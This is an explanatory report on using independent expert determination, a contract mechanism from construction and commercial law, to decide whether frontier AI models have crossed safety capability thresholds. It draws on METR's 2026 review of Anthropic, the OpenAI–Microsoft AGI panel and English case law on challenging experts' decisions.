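# Independent expert determination of frontier AI capability thresholds

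## What is a capability threshold, and who decides today whether it has been crossed?

Independent expert determination of AI capability thresholds is a proposed way to decide whether an AI model has become capable enough to call for special precautions. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, have published safety policies that tighten security or release rules once a model can do certain dangerous things. In nearly every case, the developer decides for itself whether its model has reached that point. Under expert determination, the developer would ask an outside specialist to decide and agree beforehand to accept the answer. Parties to construction and commercial contracts have long settled technical questions this way.

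A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers a duty, a restriction or a right once a model reaches it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" biological threshold, which a model reaches if it gives novices (people with only a basic technical background) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A model reaches the "High" cyber threshold if it removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets without a human. OpenAI committed not to release a model that reaches either threshold without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

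The AI-research example comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as a voluntary framework. Version 3.4 has been in effect since 8 July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for a single model to be able to do the work of all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a comparable price. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the baseline pace, so that one year brings two years of progress. The baseline is both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

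Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute (the computation used for training) and "compute multipliers", the improvements in method that get more capability from each unit of compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the pace of progress doubles only when the multipliers grow perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding multipliers takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra very tentatively raises the figure to around ten to allow for ideas getting harder to find. A staff survey showing large gains in individual productivity is therefore weak evidence that a company has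 reached the threshold.

A training-compute threshold is simpler to check than a capability threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens thus needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the threshold. Two engineers with the same training logs should agree on this, apart from some questions about what to count, and the developer can work it out before training starts. But compute is only a proxy for capability. A better-designed model may do more harm with less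 compute, and a capability threshold is meant to catch that model, though no simple calculation can show whether the model has crossed it.

### Measuring, judging and applying

Applying a capability threshold involves three separate steps. Someone measures the model, by running tests or plotting benchmark scores. Someone then judges whether the measurements meet the threshold's definition, and someone applies the consequence. For OpenAI's biological threshold, a trial might show that novices with the model complete more laboratory steps than novices without it. Someone must still judge whether the gap amounts to "meaningful" help, and further trials would not remove the need for that judgement. If it does, the consequence is that OpenAI holds back the release until safeguards are ready.

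Companies still decide almost entirely by themselves whether a threshold has been crossed, although outside organisations do a fair amount of the measuring and governments have begun to prescribe consequences. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group may ask for outside expert opinion. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and leaves approval to the company's own governance bodies. Anthropic's May 2025 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, an executive in charge of the policy. Anthropic now also submits its periodic risk reports to external review and has a channel for staff to report breaches of the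 policy.

None of those 2025 documents gave outsiders, such as customers or evaluators who had tested the model, a right to have the company's decision reopened. The developer also controls the definition of the threshold. Anthropic, for example, brought three versions of its policy into force between 29 April and 8 July 2026. There may have been good reasons for every change, but being able to rewrite the rule gives a developer more control than interpreting it alone would.

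### METR and Anthropic, August to December 2026

The best-documented case of an outsider checking a developer's work concerns the AI-research threshold. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), though AI companies have given it access to their models and free usage.

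METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, on more limited terms. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the company's February risk report and found that its evidence did not support the conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on other evidence. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a further review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although the company made no redactions.

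The larger assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October under better conditions, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described as "employee-like access". METR received training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model (list quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). The team also saw staffing data and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). However, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

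Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The public part of the argument uses Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. Scores on this index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lorica adds that the estimate drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but called this estimate subjective.

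The threshold is 2, and defensible estimates fall on both sides of it. The ratio also depends on the comparison period. METR used March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy also uses the fastest sustained pace without significant AI help as a baseline. If Anthropic had a slow period before late 2025, a possibility Brinsa mentions, the ratio would be too high. Better benchmarks would narrow the range of estimates but would not settle which baseline is right.

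Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it could state its top-level conclusions freely.

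On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had told the public in August. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before because the company's best task-based tests had become too easy for its models. In the public version, which Brinsa quotes, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic sounded less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR used the private figures to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It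 concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the company's threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed" for that date. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted text, compared the published assessment with the policy and thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November.

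On 2 November, in paperwork for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published the system card (the document describing a new model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.2, which said that Anthropic did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. On 10 November it told investors that it had determined the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the determination concerns the company's trajectory. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish forecasts of future models' metrics.

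METR had the final say on its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic had the final say on what METR could see and publish and on whether the threshold was met. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee in the British House of Commons, has since asked for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter of 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not hand over the text, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

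### Should developers keep the decision?

The developer knows the most. METR needed eleven weeks to learn what Anthropic's researchers see every day, and it never used the models in question. The developer can also act sooner. This matters because Anthropic can treat this threshold as met when it expects to cross it, whereas a faster pace shows up in benchmark trends only after the research behind it is finished. Some of the evidence would also be dangerous or commercially valuable in other hands, and Anthropic cites both concerns as reasons for confidentiality. For this threshold, safety alone gives some support for confidentiality, since a document explaining how one laboratory doubled its pace could help others do the same.

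A positive finding creates more work for the developer. At the AI-research threshold, Anthropic's plans include recording its critical AI-development activity and carrying out ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments, which check whether models behave as intended. In other cases, a positive finding may delay a product. When honest estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, a company that would prefer "no" can reach it through a series of individually reasonable choices, without acting in bad faith. Cautious and hurried readers alike then take "not yet by a factor of 2" as a clear negative.

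The autumn's events also weaken the developer's claim that it knows more and can act faster than others. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and its staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. If the July models had crossed the threshold, the declaration came almost four months late. Byrne points out in his letter that a good reason for not publishing material does not by itself justify refusing to show it to someone in confidence. METR had seen most of the important material without publishing it. Confidentiality limits how far the public can check a decision, whoever makes it, but it does not require the developer to make it.

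An outside decision-maker would not necessarily have reversed Anthropic's answer. Most of METR's researchers leaned toward the company's answer for July, and in November Anthropic voluntarily declared the threshold met during a share offering. An outside decision-maker would more likely have provided an earlier and plainer account of how close the call was. A binding outside decision would matter more with a developer less willing to announce bad news.

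### The possible deciders

A regulator, rather than the developer, could decide whether a threshold has been crossed. It can compel disclosure and is accountable to the public, but it needs legal authority and staff who understand the evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment, which would inform legislators but would not settle whether the threshold has been crossed. A court or an arbitrator (a private judge the parties choose) could rule after hearing evidence and arguments from both sides. That takes time and requires a dispute between parties with enforceable rights, and a voluntary policy gives outsiders few grounds to sue.

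An independent expert would have the narrower job of investigating and answering one defined technical question, and the developer would be bound by contract to accept the answer. METR's team did much of the investigating that such an expert would do, but it had no mandate to settle whether Anthropic had met the threshold, and Anthropic had not promised to treat the team's answer as final.

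## How does expert determination work, and has it been tried for AI?

Engineering contracts often guarantee performance. The builder of a power station, for example, guarantees a certain output and agrees to pay the owner for every megawatt by which the finished plant falls short. Whether the plant has met the guarantee is a technical question that can determine large payments, and the two sides can agree in the contract to let an engineer answer it. The nearest equivalent in AI is a 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which required a panel of experts to confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most human work. No public record shows that the panel ever met, so the practical experience comes from older industries.

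### A disputed power station

Suppose a contractor has guaranteed that a gas turbine plant will produce 400 megawatts at an air temperature of 15°C. Gas turbines produce less power in warm air, so the contract includes a table of corrections for tests on warmer days. On test day the temperature is 27°C and the meters read 374 megawatts. The table gives a correction factor of 0.94, so the corrected output is 374 ÷ 0.94, or about 397.9 megawatts. That is 2.1 megawatts short, and at the agreed $500,000 per megawatt the contractor owes a little over $1 million. But the contractor argues that the owner's staff let the air filters clog, and that this reduced output by 3 megawatts. If those are added back, the corrected output is 377 ÷ 0.94, or about 401.1 megawatts, and the contractor owes nothing.

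To settle a technical dispute about filters, a judge would hear conflicting evidence from two hired engineers, whereas an engineer acting as expert can inspect the filters. Haynes Boone's *You do the maths* (2026), a law firm's overview of English practice, lists compliance with performance criteria among the typical questions for an expert, along with share valuations and royalty calculations.

The expert's authority comes from a clause in the contract. In the model clause in the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) *Expert Rules* (2015), the parties first agree to send any dispute about a named part of the contract to an expert, then agree in a second sentence that the expert's findings will bind them. Without that second sentence, the findings are only advisory. Under the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) *Expert Determination Rules* (2021), a determination is binding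 unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Someone who adapts a WIPO clause for use with the ICC rules and misses this difference could end up with an advisory opinion instead of a binding decision.

Either side can then start the process by sending ICC a written request and a non-refundable $5,000. The request describes the dispute, the expert's task, the qualifications wanted and the desired timetable. Under WIPO's rules, the other side has 14 days to answer. Both sets of rules let the expert proceed if a party refuses to take part, but a party can still obstruct the appointment by rejecting every candidate or haggling over the expert's terms. In a 2023 case described by Haynes Boone, the English High Court assumed that anyone who signs an expert determination clause has an implied duty to cooperate in the appointment. Getting a court order to enforce that duty takes time and money, however.

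The parties may nominate an expert together, and if they cannot agree, ICC appoints one. The expert can be a person or a firm. Before taking the job, the candidate signs a statement of impartiality and independence and discloses anything that might cast doubt on either.

The expert next consults both sides and writes down the instructions, which ICC calls the expert's mission. They list the issues to decide and the procedure to follow, and the expert can change them only after consulting the parties again. For the power station, the expert might have to decide what the corrected output was on the day of the test and how much power was lost because of the dirty filters, but not who should pay for new filters. If the expert answers a different question from the one in the instructions, the determination may not bind anyone.

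Both sides now send in their evidence, such as meter calibrations and maintenance records, and comment on each other's. Under ICC's rules, they must hand over every document the expert considers necessary and give free access to any place the expert needs to visit. Under WIPO's rules, the expert may inspect any site, product or process. If a party disobeys a direction without good cause, the WIPO rules also allow the expert to draw whatever inferences seem appropriate. For example, if an owner will not produce the filter records, the expert might assume the filters were dirty.

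Experts can also make their own inquiries. According to a 2004 English judgment quoted by Haynes Boone, they may reach their own conclusion whatever the parties have submitted, and they generally have no duty to show the parties what they found. The power station's expert could clean the filters and rerun the test, or ask the turbine's manufacturer for data. This saves time, but a mistake in the expert's private work may go unnoticed until the decision arrives. Both bodies offer a modest safeguard. ICC staff read the draft before the expert signs it and can point out problems of substance, though they cannot change the answer. WIPO gives the parties 30 days after the decision to request corrections of clerical or computational errors.

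The expert issues a written determination, with reasons unless the parties have agreed to do without them. If the expert puts the corrected output at 397.9 megawatts, the contractor has to pay. If the contractor refuses, the owner can sue for the money, and the court will not reconsider the engineering findings unless the contractor can show one of a few recognised defects in the determination.

Under both sets of rules, the parties split the costs equally unless they agree otherwise. ICC sets the expert's hourly rate and forbids separate fee arrangements between the expert and the parties. It normally caps its own administrative charge at $50,000, even for a dispute worth more than $100 million. Under English law the parties can in principle sue a negligent expert, so experts need protection from the losing side. ICC excludes liability as far as the law allows, and WIPO excludes it except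 for deliberate wrongdoing. Without this protection, few engineers would decide a $100 million dispute for an hourly fee. An AI clause should copy it, because a small nonprofit that evaluates AI models would face the same risk of being sued if its finding delayed a major product.

### Arbitration and litigation compared

An arbitrator is closer to a judge than to an investigator. ICC's *Arbitration Rules Mediation Rules* (2026) describe arbitration as a formal procedure that leads to a binding, enforceable decision from a neutral tribunal. The main differences in English law are these:

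| | Expert determination | Arbitration | Litigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The expert investigates; witnesses and hearings are rare | The tribunal decides on the evidence and arguments of both sides | The judge does the same, usually in public, and can order outsiders to give evidence |
| Reasons | Depend on the contract or the chosen rules | The tribunal gives them unless the parties agree otherwise | The judge gives them |
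| Appeal | None, though a court can set the decision aside on narrow grounds | On a point of law, with permission, unless the parties exclude it; a court can also set an award aside for serious procedural failings | To a higher court, usually with permission |
| Enforcement | The winner sues for breach of contract | Courts in more than 170 countries enforce awards under a 1958 treaty, the New York Convention | The court enforces its own judgment; enforcement abroad depends on treaties and local law |

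Expert determination has an advantage for AI because the expert is free to investigate and could run tests directly. Arbitration works best when each side can produce evidence against the other, and an outsider who challenges a developer's view of its own model usually has very little. Even METR did not try Anthropic's unreleased models in the autumn of 2026, so an arbitrator hearing a dispute about them would have depended on what Anthropic chose to submit or what the tribunal could obtain from it.

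Enforcement is the weak point of using expert determination for AI. If the power station's contractor ignores the determination, the owner has lost a definite sum and has a clear reason to sue for it. But when a developer ignores a finding that its model has crossed a biological threshold, most of the people at risk are not parties to the contract. The other party to the contract may have lost nothing that a court could measure, and may even want the model released. A contract can partly address this by giving a named body the right to seek a court order that stops the release.

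An expert determination scheme for AI could also include an arbitrator. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) offers a clause under which an expert first gives a non-binding finding and an arbitrator then settles any remaining dispute. A version for AI could make the expert's finding binding on the technical question and limit the arbitrator to ordering compliance. The award would then be enforceable in most of the countries where a large developer operates. However, arbitration would add time, and a developer in a hurry to release could use it to contest the expert's finding.

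### The architect who judges the client's builder

Building contracts had a quick, cheap decision-maker long before bodies such as ICC wrote rules for experts. The owner, whom these contracts call the employer, hired an architect or engineer to design the works and supervise construction. The same person certified how much the builder had earned each month, whether the work was good enough and whether the builder deserved extra time for a delay, and payment depended on these certificates. The certifier was the employer's paid agent for some purposes but had to decide fairly between employer and builder for others.

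An obvious flaw in this arrangement is that an architect who was late with the drawings may have to decide whether late drawings delayed the builder. The employer may also pressure the architect, as happened in *Hickman v Roberts* (1913). The architect had told the builder that he could not issue a certificate against his clients' instructions, whatever his own view. The House of Lords held that the employer could not use the missing certificate as a defence. In *Sutcliffe v Thackrah* (1974), the architects had certified payment for defective work, and the builder later became insolvent. The Lords allowed the employer to recover from the architects for negligence, and rejected the argument that their duty to be fair to both sides gave them a judge's immunity.

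Certifiers have survived all this because they know the job and can decide small questions as they come up. The standard contracts of FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, still use one, called the engineer. Under the 2017 editions, the employer pays the engineer, but the engineer must act neutrally when making a determination. The engineer first tries to get the two sides to agree and, if that fails, has 42 days to decide. A party that dislikes the result can take it to a dispute board and then to arbitration.

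An executive who decides whether a company's own model has crossed a threshold resembles a certifier in that both know the work from the inside and depend on the organisation that pays them. But an engineer under a FIDIC contract must be neutral towards the other side, and somebody independent can reopen the engineer's decision. The 2025 policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave outsiders neither protection. A developer could still make the first decision, since it knows the model and can act quickly, if an independent expert could replace that decision. An outside evaluator paid to act as certifier would also depend on its payer, so its decisions would need the same independent review.

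### What a clause has to settle

Drafters of an expert determination clause must settle eight points: the question for the expert, what triggers the process, how the expert is appointed, access to evidence, the standard of proof, the deadline, the effect of the decision and how anyone can challenge it. The ICC and WIPO rules cover some of these points reasonably well for AI but do not address others.

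"Is the corrected output at least 400 megawatts at 15°C?" is a very good question to send to an expert. A dispute over the London Stadium shows what can happen with a worse one. The contract entitled the stadium's owner to a payment if the shareholders of West Ham United, the football club that plays there, sold shares at a high enough price, and it required an expert to do the calculation. When a buyer took both shares and an option on more, the parties disagreed about whether the word "or" in a definition allowed the expert to add two valuations together. They picked a senior barrister, who gave his answer in February 2023. They then litigated over whether it was binding until 2026, when the Court of Appeal held that it was. Haynes Boone conclude that disputes about the meaning of a contract may not suit expert determination, even when the contract contains a formula.

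Anthropic's AI-research threshold has the same problem, since the choice of baseline depends on how one reads the policy. A clause should specify the baseline or state that the expert may interpret it. It should also specify which version of the policy applies, so the developer cannot change the definition while the expert is working.

The trigger for a determination needs more change than anything else. Either party to the power station contract knows when the test has happened and can request a determination. With AI, the developer finds out first, perhaps months before anyone else, and a developer that would rather not know the answer can choose not to ask. Better triggers are events the developer cannot easily avoid or hide, such as a planned release, a training run above a set amount of compute, or a fixed date every few months. Letting an outside body demand a determination would also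 help, but that body would often be acting on old information.

The clause should name the body that will choose the expert if the parties cannot agree, and describe the qualifications the expert needs. The London Stadium contract left the parties to agree on the relevant expertise after a dispute had arisen. Haynes Boone advise against this, since by then the parties may not agree on much. They add that drafters who cannot tell what expertise a question will require should consider whether an expert should decide it at all. This warning applies to AI. Judging whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help in making a pathogen requires knowledge of biology, trial design and model testing, so one person may not be enough.

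The ICC's wording on access is worth copying almost unchanged, since it would have given METR a right to the documents that Anthropic was free to withhold. An AI clause should specify that access includes training records, staff, and a version of the model without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. WIPO's rule on inferences would help enforce this right, because a developer that withheld a test result would risk a finding that the model had crossed the threshold.

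WIPO's rules let the expert decide who may see confidential material and on what conditions, which suits a laboratory worried about revealing its methods. By default, though, everyone involved must also keep secret both the determination and the fact that it took place. That is sensible when two companies are arguing over a patent, but it would be a mistake for a threshold that protects the public. The contract should therefore require the expert to publish at least the answer and as much of the reasoning as is safe.

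Neither ICC nor WIPO sets a standard of proof, which matters when a result is close. If the power station's test is accurate to within 1 per cent, a corrected output of 397.9 megawatts means the true figure could be anything from about 394 to 402. The plant has probably missed its guarantee, but it passes if the contract gives the contractor the benefit of the test's margin of error. Similarly, suppose an expert puts the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 40 per cent. The model has not crossed it if the clause requires a crossing to be more likely than not, but the same evidence counts as a crossing if the clause presumes one unless the developer can get that chance below 10 per cent. The people who write the clause should choose the standard, because the choice depends on how much risk to accept.

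The rules also set no fixed deadline. The ICC's expert draws up a timetable after consulting the parties, and WIPO's must proceed with "due expedition". Delay in a dispute about a power station mostly costs interest, but a late answer about an AI model may arrive after its release, so the clause has to state both a date and what happens if the expert misses it. Under FIDIC's contracts, a claim counts as rejected if the engineer runs out of time. For AI, the safer default is to keep the developer's precautions in force until the expert has found that the model does not need them. That also gives the developer a reason to hand over its evidence promptly.

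The expert's finding should trigger a specific duty, such as holding back a release or tightening security, without a further decision by the developer. Otherwise the developer can accept that its model has crossed the threshold but still dispute what it must do as a result. The clause should also specify whether the expert decides only on the model's capability or also on the adequacy of the safeguards, since those are different jobs. It should list the permitted grounds for challenging a finding, set a short time limit for challenges and specify whether the finding stands in the meantime.

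### OpenAI, Microsoft and the AGI panel

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The word "pre-AGI" limited the deal, because once OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft's rights would not extend to later technology.

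The 36-page contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The wording closely follows the charter that OpenAI published in April 2018. The definition works well enough as a statement of ambition, but an expert would have difficulty judging whether a system meets it. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that many jobs have no clear economic value, and that it may be impossible to measure what a system can do at work before anyone deploys it.

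Under the earlier arrangement between Microsoft and OpenAI, OpenAI's board had the sole authority to declare AGI, with no role for an independent expert, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars on terms that OpenAI could end by making that declaration.

A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a financial test. In December 2024 the news site The Information, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors, reported that AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work and also be able to generate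 that much profit. Profit is easier to measure than performance at such work, but the reported test concerned the ability to generate it. An expert applying the test early would have had to forecast OpenAI's business years ahead, because the company was losing money and did not expect an annual profit before 2029. The figure also would not work as a safety threshold, since a model could be very dangerous and earn little.

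The agreement of 28 October 2025 introduced a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. It accompanied OpenAI's restructuring as a more conventional company, in which Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent, worth around $135 billion according to Fortune (2025). According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop its models, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, although the payments would be spread over a longer period. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel found, and would cover models made after AGI.

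The published terms settle only some of the eight points:

| Point | What OpenAI announced | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether OpenAI has reached AGI | The definition |
| Trigger | A declaration by OpenAI | What counts as a declaration; whether Microsoft could demand a finding |
| Appointment | An "independent expert panel" | The panel's size, members and qualifications, and who would choose them |
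| Access | Nothing | What the panel could see and test |
| Standard of proof | Nothing | How sure the panel had to be |
| Deadline | None for the panel; 2030 as the latest end of the research rights | How long the panel could take, and what would happen meanwhile |
| Effect | The research rights end, and so does the revenue share | Whether exclusivity ends with the declaration or with the panel's finding |
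| Challenge | Nothing | Whether either company could contest the finding |

The contract may cover all of this. Two rich companies with good lawyers wrote it, and they had no obligation to publish the details. InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had also filed the draft prospectus for its stock-market listing confidentially. The announcement is therefore of limited use as a model for drafting an AI clause, because the public has not seen the parts that are hardest to write.

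It mattered that a declaration was left undefined. In late 2025 Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had earlier dismissed such claims as "senseless benchmark hacking" and suggested that the real test was 10 per cent growth in the world economy. Reuters reports both comments, and that OpenAI was sending Microsoft about 20 per cent of its revenue, a payment that would essentially disappear if AGI arrived. Altman's remark does not seem to have had any contractual effect. But with so much money at stake, a clause should require formal written notice to prevent disputes over whether a remark in an interview counts as a declaration.

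Safety thresholds give developers the opposite incentive to the one OpenAI had. OpenAI stood to gain from a finding of AGI, so it could be relied on to start the process, and the panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration. A developer facing a safety threshold usually gains from a finding that it has not been crossed, so the danger is a late declaration or none at all. Under a clause copied from the October agreement, such a developer could avoid the experts altogether by declaring nothing. But the agreement also ended Microsoft's research rights after 2030 even if the panel never met, so Microsoft could not keep them forever by obstructing the process. A safety clause could similarly set a date on which stricter precautions would take effect unless the experts had found them unnecessary.

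Besides the panel, the contract set compute limits that would apply to Microsoft's models if it used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before any declaration. OpenAI described these limits as far above the scale of the leading systems of 2025. Engineers can check such a limit against training records without deciding what AGI is. Reuters reports a similar change in catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters such as hurricanes. After a five-year legal fight over a 2008 storm, the market shifted towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. These triggers cause fewer disputes, but like compute thresholds they can miss the event they are meant to capture.

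On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). They did not quote the definition or describe the process. OpenAI announced new funding and new partners the same day, and the companies said they issued the statement to show that none of this changed their relationship.

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms. Under the agreement of 27 April, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue until the end of 2030, but the total is now capped and the payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI or a panel. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. That is a reasonable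 reading of the payment terms, but OpenAI did not explicitly say that it had abolished the panel or explain what happened to the research rights.

No public record shows that OpenAI made a formal declaration, that anyone appointed the panel's members or that they considered any evidence, so the revised terms don't show that the panel failed. OpenAI said both companies wanted more certainty and flexibility. Still, each revision reduced what depended on the finding. In 2019 the finding marked the limit of Microsoft's licence. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft would have kept its access to models and products whatever the finding, and since April 2026 the revenue payments have depended on dates and a cap. The companies could use dates because they were dividing money. A date cannot replace OpenAI's biological threshold, because the precautions have to start when a model can help a novice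 make a weapon, and nobody knows in advance when that will be.

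## When will a court set an expert's decision aside?

The AGI panel made no known finding that OpenAI or Microsoft could challenge, but English judges have dealt for decades with challenges to decisions by valuers, accountants and cargo inspectors. Their starting point is that the losing side must accept the expert's decision even if it is wrong.

### A mistake is not enough

In *Campbell v Edwards* (1976), a landlord had agreed to pay a departing tenant whatever price a jointly chosen surveyor put on the lease, and then obtained much lower valuations elsewhere. The Court of Appeal held the landlord to the original price. Lord Denning called this simply the law of contract, in a passage the court quoted in *Barclays Bank Plc v Nylon Capital LLP* (2011). People who agree to accept an honest valuer's figure have to accept the valuer's mistakes too. Otherwise the loser could always reopen the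 price by hiring another surveyor.

A court will rarely set an expert's decision aside because the procedure was unfair. English law does not require experts to follow the rules of natural justice, which include each side's right to answer the other's case. No statute governs expert determination as the Arbitration Act 1996 governs arbitration, so a party that wants a hearing, or a right to see the other side's evidence, has to negotiate it into the contract.

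A court can set a decision aside for fraud even if, as Haynes Boone note, the fraud did not change the result. Lord Denning said that "fraud or collusion unravels everything". A developer that secretly gave the expert a weakened version of its model would probably lose the benefit of the finding. But the other side would have to prove deliberate deception, which is hard because models often underperform in tests for innocent reasons. A court can also set a decision aside if the expert was biased.

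### Departing from instructions

A court will also release the parties if the expert did not do the job they agreed on. In the 1989 case *Jones v Sherwood*, a share purchase agreement tied the price to a company's sales and left accountants to determine the amount of those sales. The accountants gave a figure without reasons, according to isurv's *Jones and another v Sherwood Computer Services plc*, and the losing side objected that they had left out certain transactions. The Court of Appeal upheld the figure because the accountants had done precisely what the parties had asked. Lord Justice Dillon said the result would have been different if they had valued the wrong number of shares, or shares in the wrong company.

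The courts apply this ground strictly. In *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), a contract for a cargo of gasoil set a maximum density of 0.876 kilograms per litre and named the laboratory method for measuring it. The inspectors used a newer, more accurate method and got 0.8750, which was a pass. Steamship Mutual's *Cargo Quality* (2002), a shipping insurer's account of the case, reports that both sides accepted that the named method would also have given a pass. The Court of Appeal still held that the result did not bind the buyer, who had agreed to accept only the result of the named method. A departure from the expert's instructions therefore makes the decision non-binding even if it did not affect the result, unless the departure was so trivial that it obviously could not matter to either party.

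Two years earlier, the High Court had reached a similar result in a dispute over shares in a North Sea oil field. The expert had mapped the seabed with software other than the package the contract required. CMS Law-Now's *Shell UK Ltd and Others v Enterprise Oil plc* (1999) explains that Enterprise could not repeat his work exactly on its own system because it would have had to guess his settings. The judge held that this freed Enterprise from the decision, without first determining whether the software had changed anyone's share.

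An expert can also depart from instructions by doing too little. Clyde & Co's *Setting Aside An Expert Determination* (2014) describes *Shafi v Rutherford*, in which an expert valuing a share in a dental practice noticed errors in the accounts but thought it was not his job to correct them. The Court of Appeal disagreed and ordered a new determination by a different expert.

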